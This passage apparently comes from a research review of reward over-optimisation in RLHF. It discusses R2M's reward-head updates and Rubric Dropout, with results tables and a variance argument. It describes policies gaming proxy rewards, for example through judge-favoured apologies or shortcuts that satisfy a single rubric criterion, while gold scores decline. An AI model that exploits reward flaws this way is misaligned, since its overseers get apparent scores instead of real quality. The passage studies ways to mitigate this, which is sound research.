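| R2M without updates | 24.4% |

Updating the reward head alone was hardly better than further training beforehand. R2M beat both, but only when it combined the updates with the policy's hidden states. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, while further training beforehand and updating only the head each lowered it to about 67%. Larger scores are unlikely to explain R2M's gains, because the gains were just as large with GRPO, which in its usual form cancels uniform changes in scale.

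However, R2M adds no new information about what people prefer, because its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model scores apologies too highly, an apology may become the chosen answer, and the update will reinforce the mistake. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), a follow-up, uses a contrastive objective to update the reward head on the policy's current answers, but it also relies on the reward model to sort them into good and bad.

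R2M's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback still rose to 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the standard reward model, so the updates did more than reinforce mistakes. Policies trained with R2M also moved further from their starting point and had higher win rates. This is consistent with gold reward peaking later, but Huang and colleagues didn't plot gold reward against KL divergence, so the higher win rates could also come from gold reward rising faster at first.

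### Changing the criteria at every step

A reward can also change during training without using any information from the policy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. At each training step, their method randomly removes some criteria, the same ones for every answer to a prompt.

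They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score. Without dropout, the gold score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The table compares peak scores with averages over steps 400 to 600 for this experiment and a parallel one on science questions.

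| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. All three science runs peaked near step 200, and the gold score then fell by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The difference persisted when training ran for two full passes over the data. On medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse average score late in training than removing none. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently, probably because a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same shortcut.

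Averaged over many steps, dropout rewards the same things as the full rubric. If f is the share of criteria removed, an answer's average advantage over the other answers shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO cancels by rescaling. What remains is noise with variance

f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer's result on it differs from the group average. Suppose one answer gains 4 points from a single criterion and another gains 1 point from each of four. At f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Noisier rewards slow learning, so shortcuts that satisfy only one criterion should spread more slowly than broad improvements.

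Slower learning may not be the whole explanation. In the longer runs, Yang and colleagues compared policies at points where the training judge had wrongly credited them with the same number of criteria. After the first pass over the data, the dropout policy had a higher gold score at every such point on medical questions and at nearly every one on science questions. Each condition had only one run. Dropout can't correct the judge, so a policy can still gain reward from any criterion that the judge consistently misapplies.
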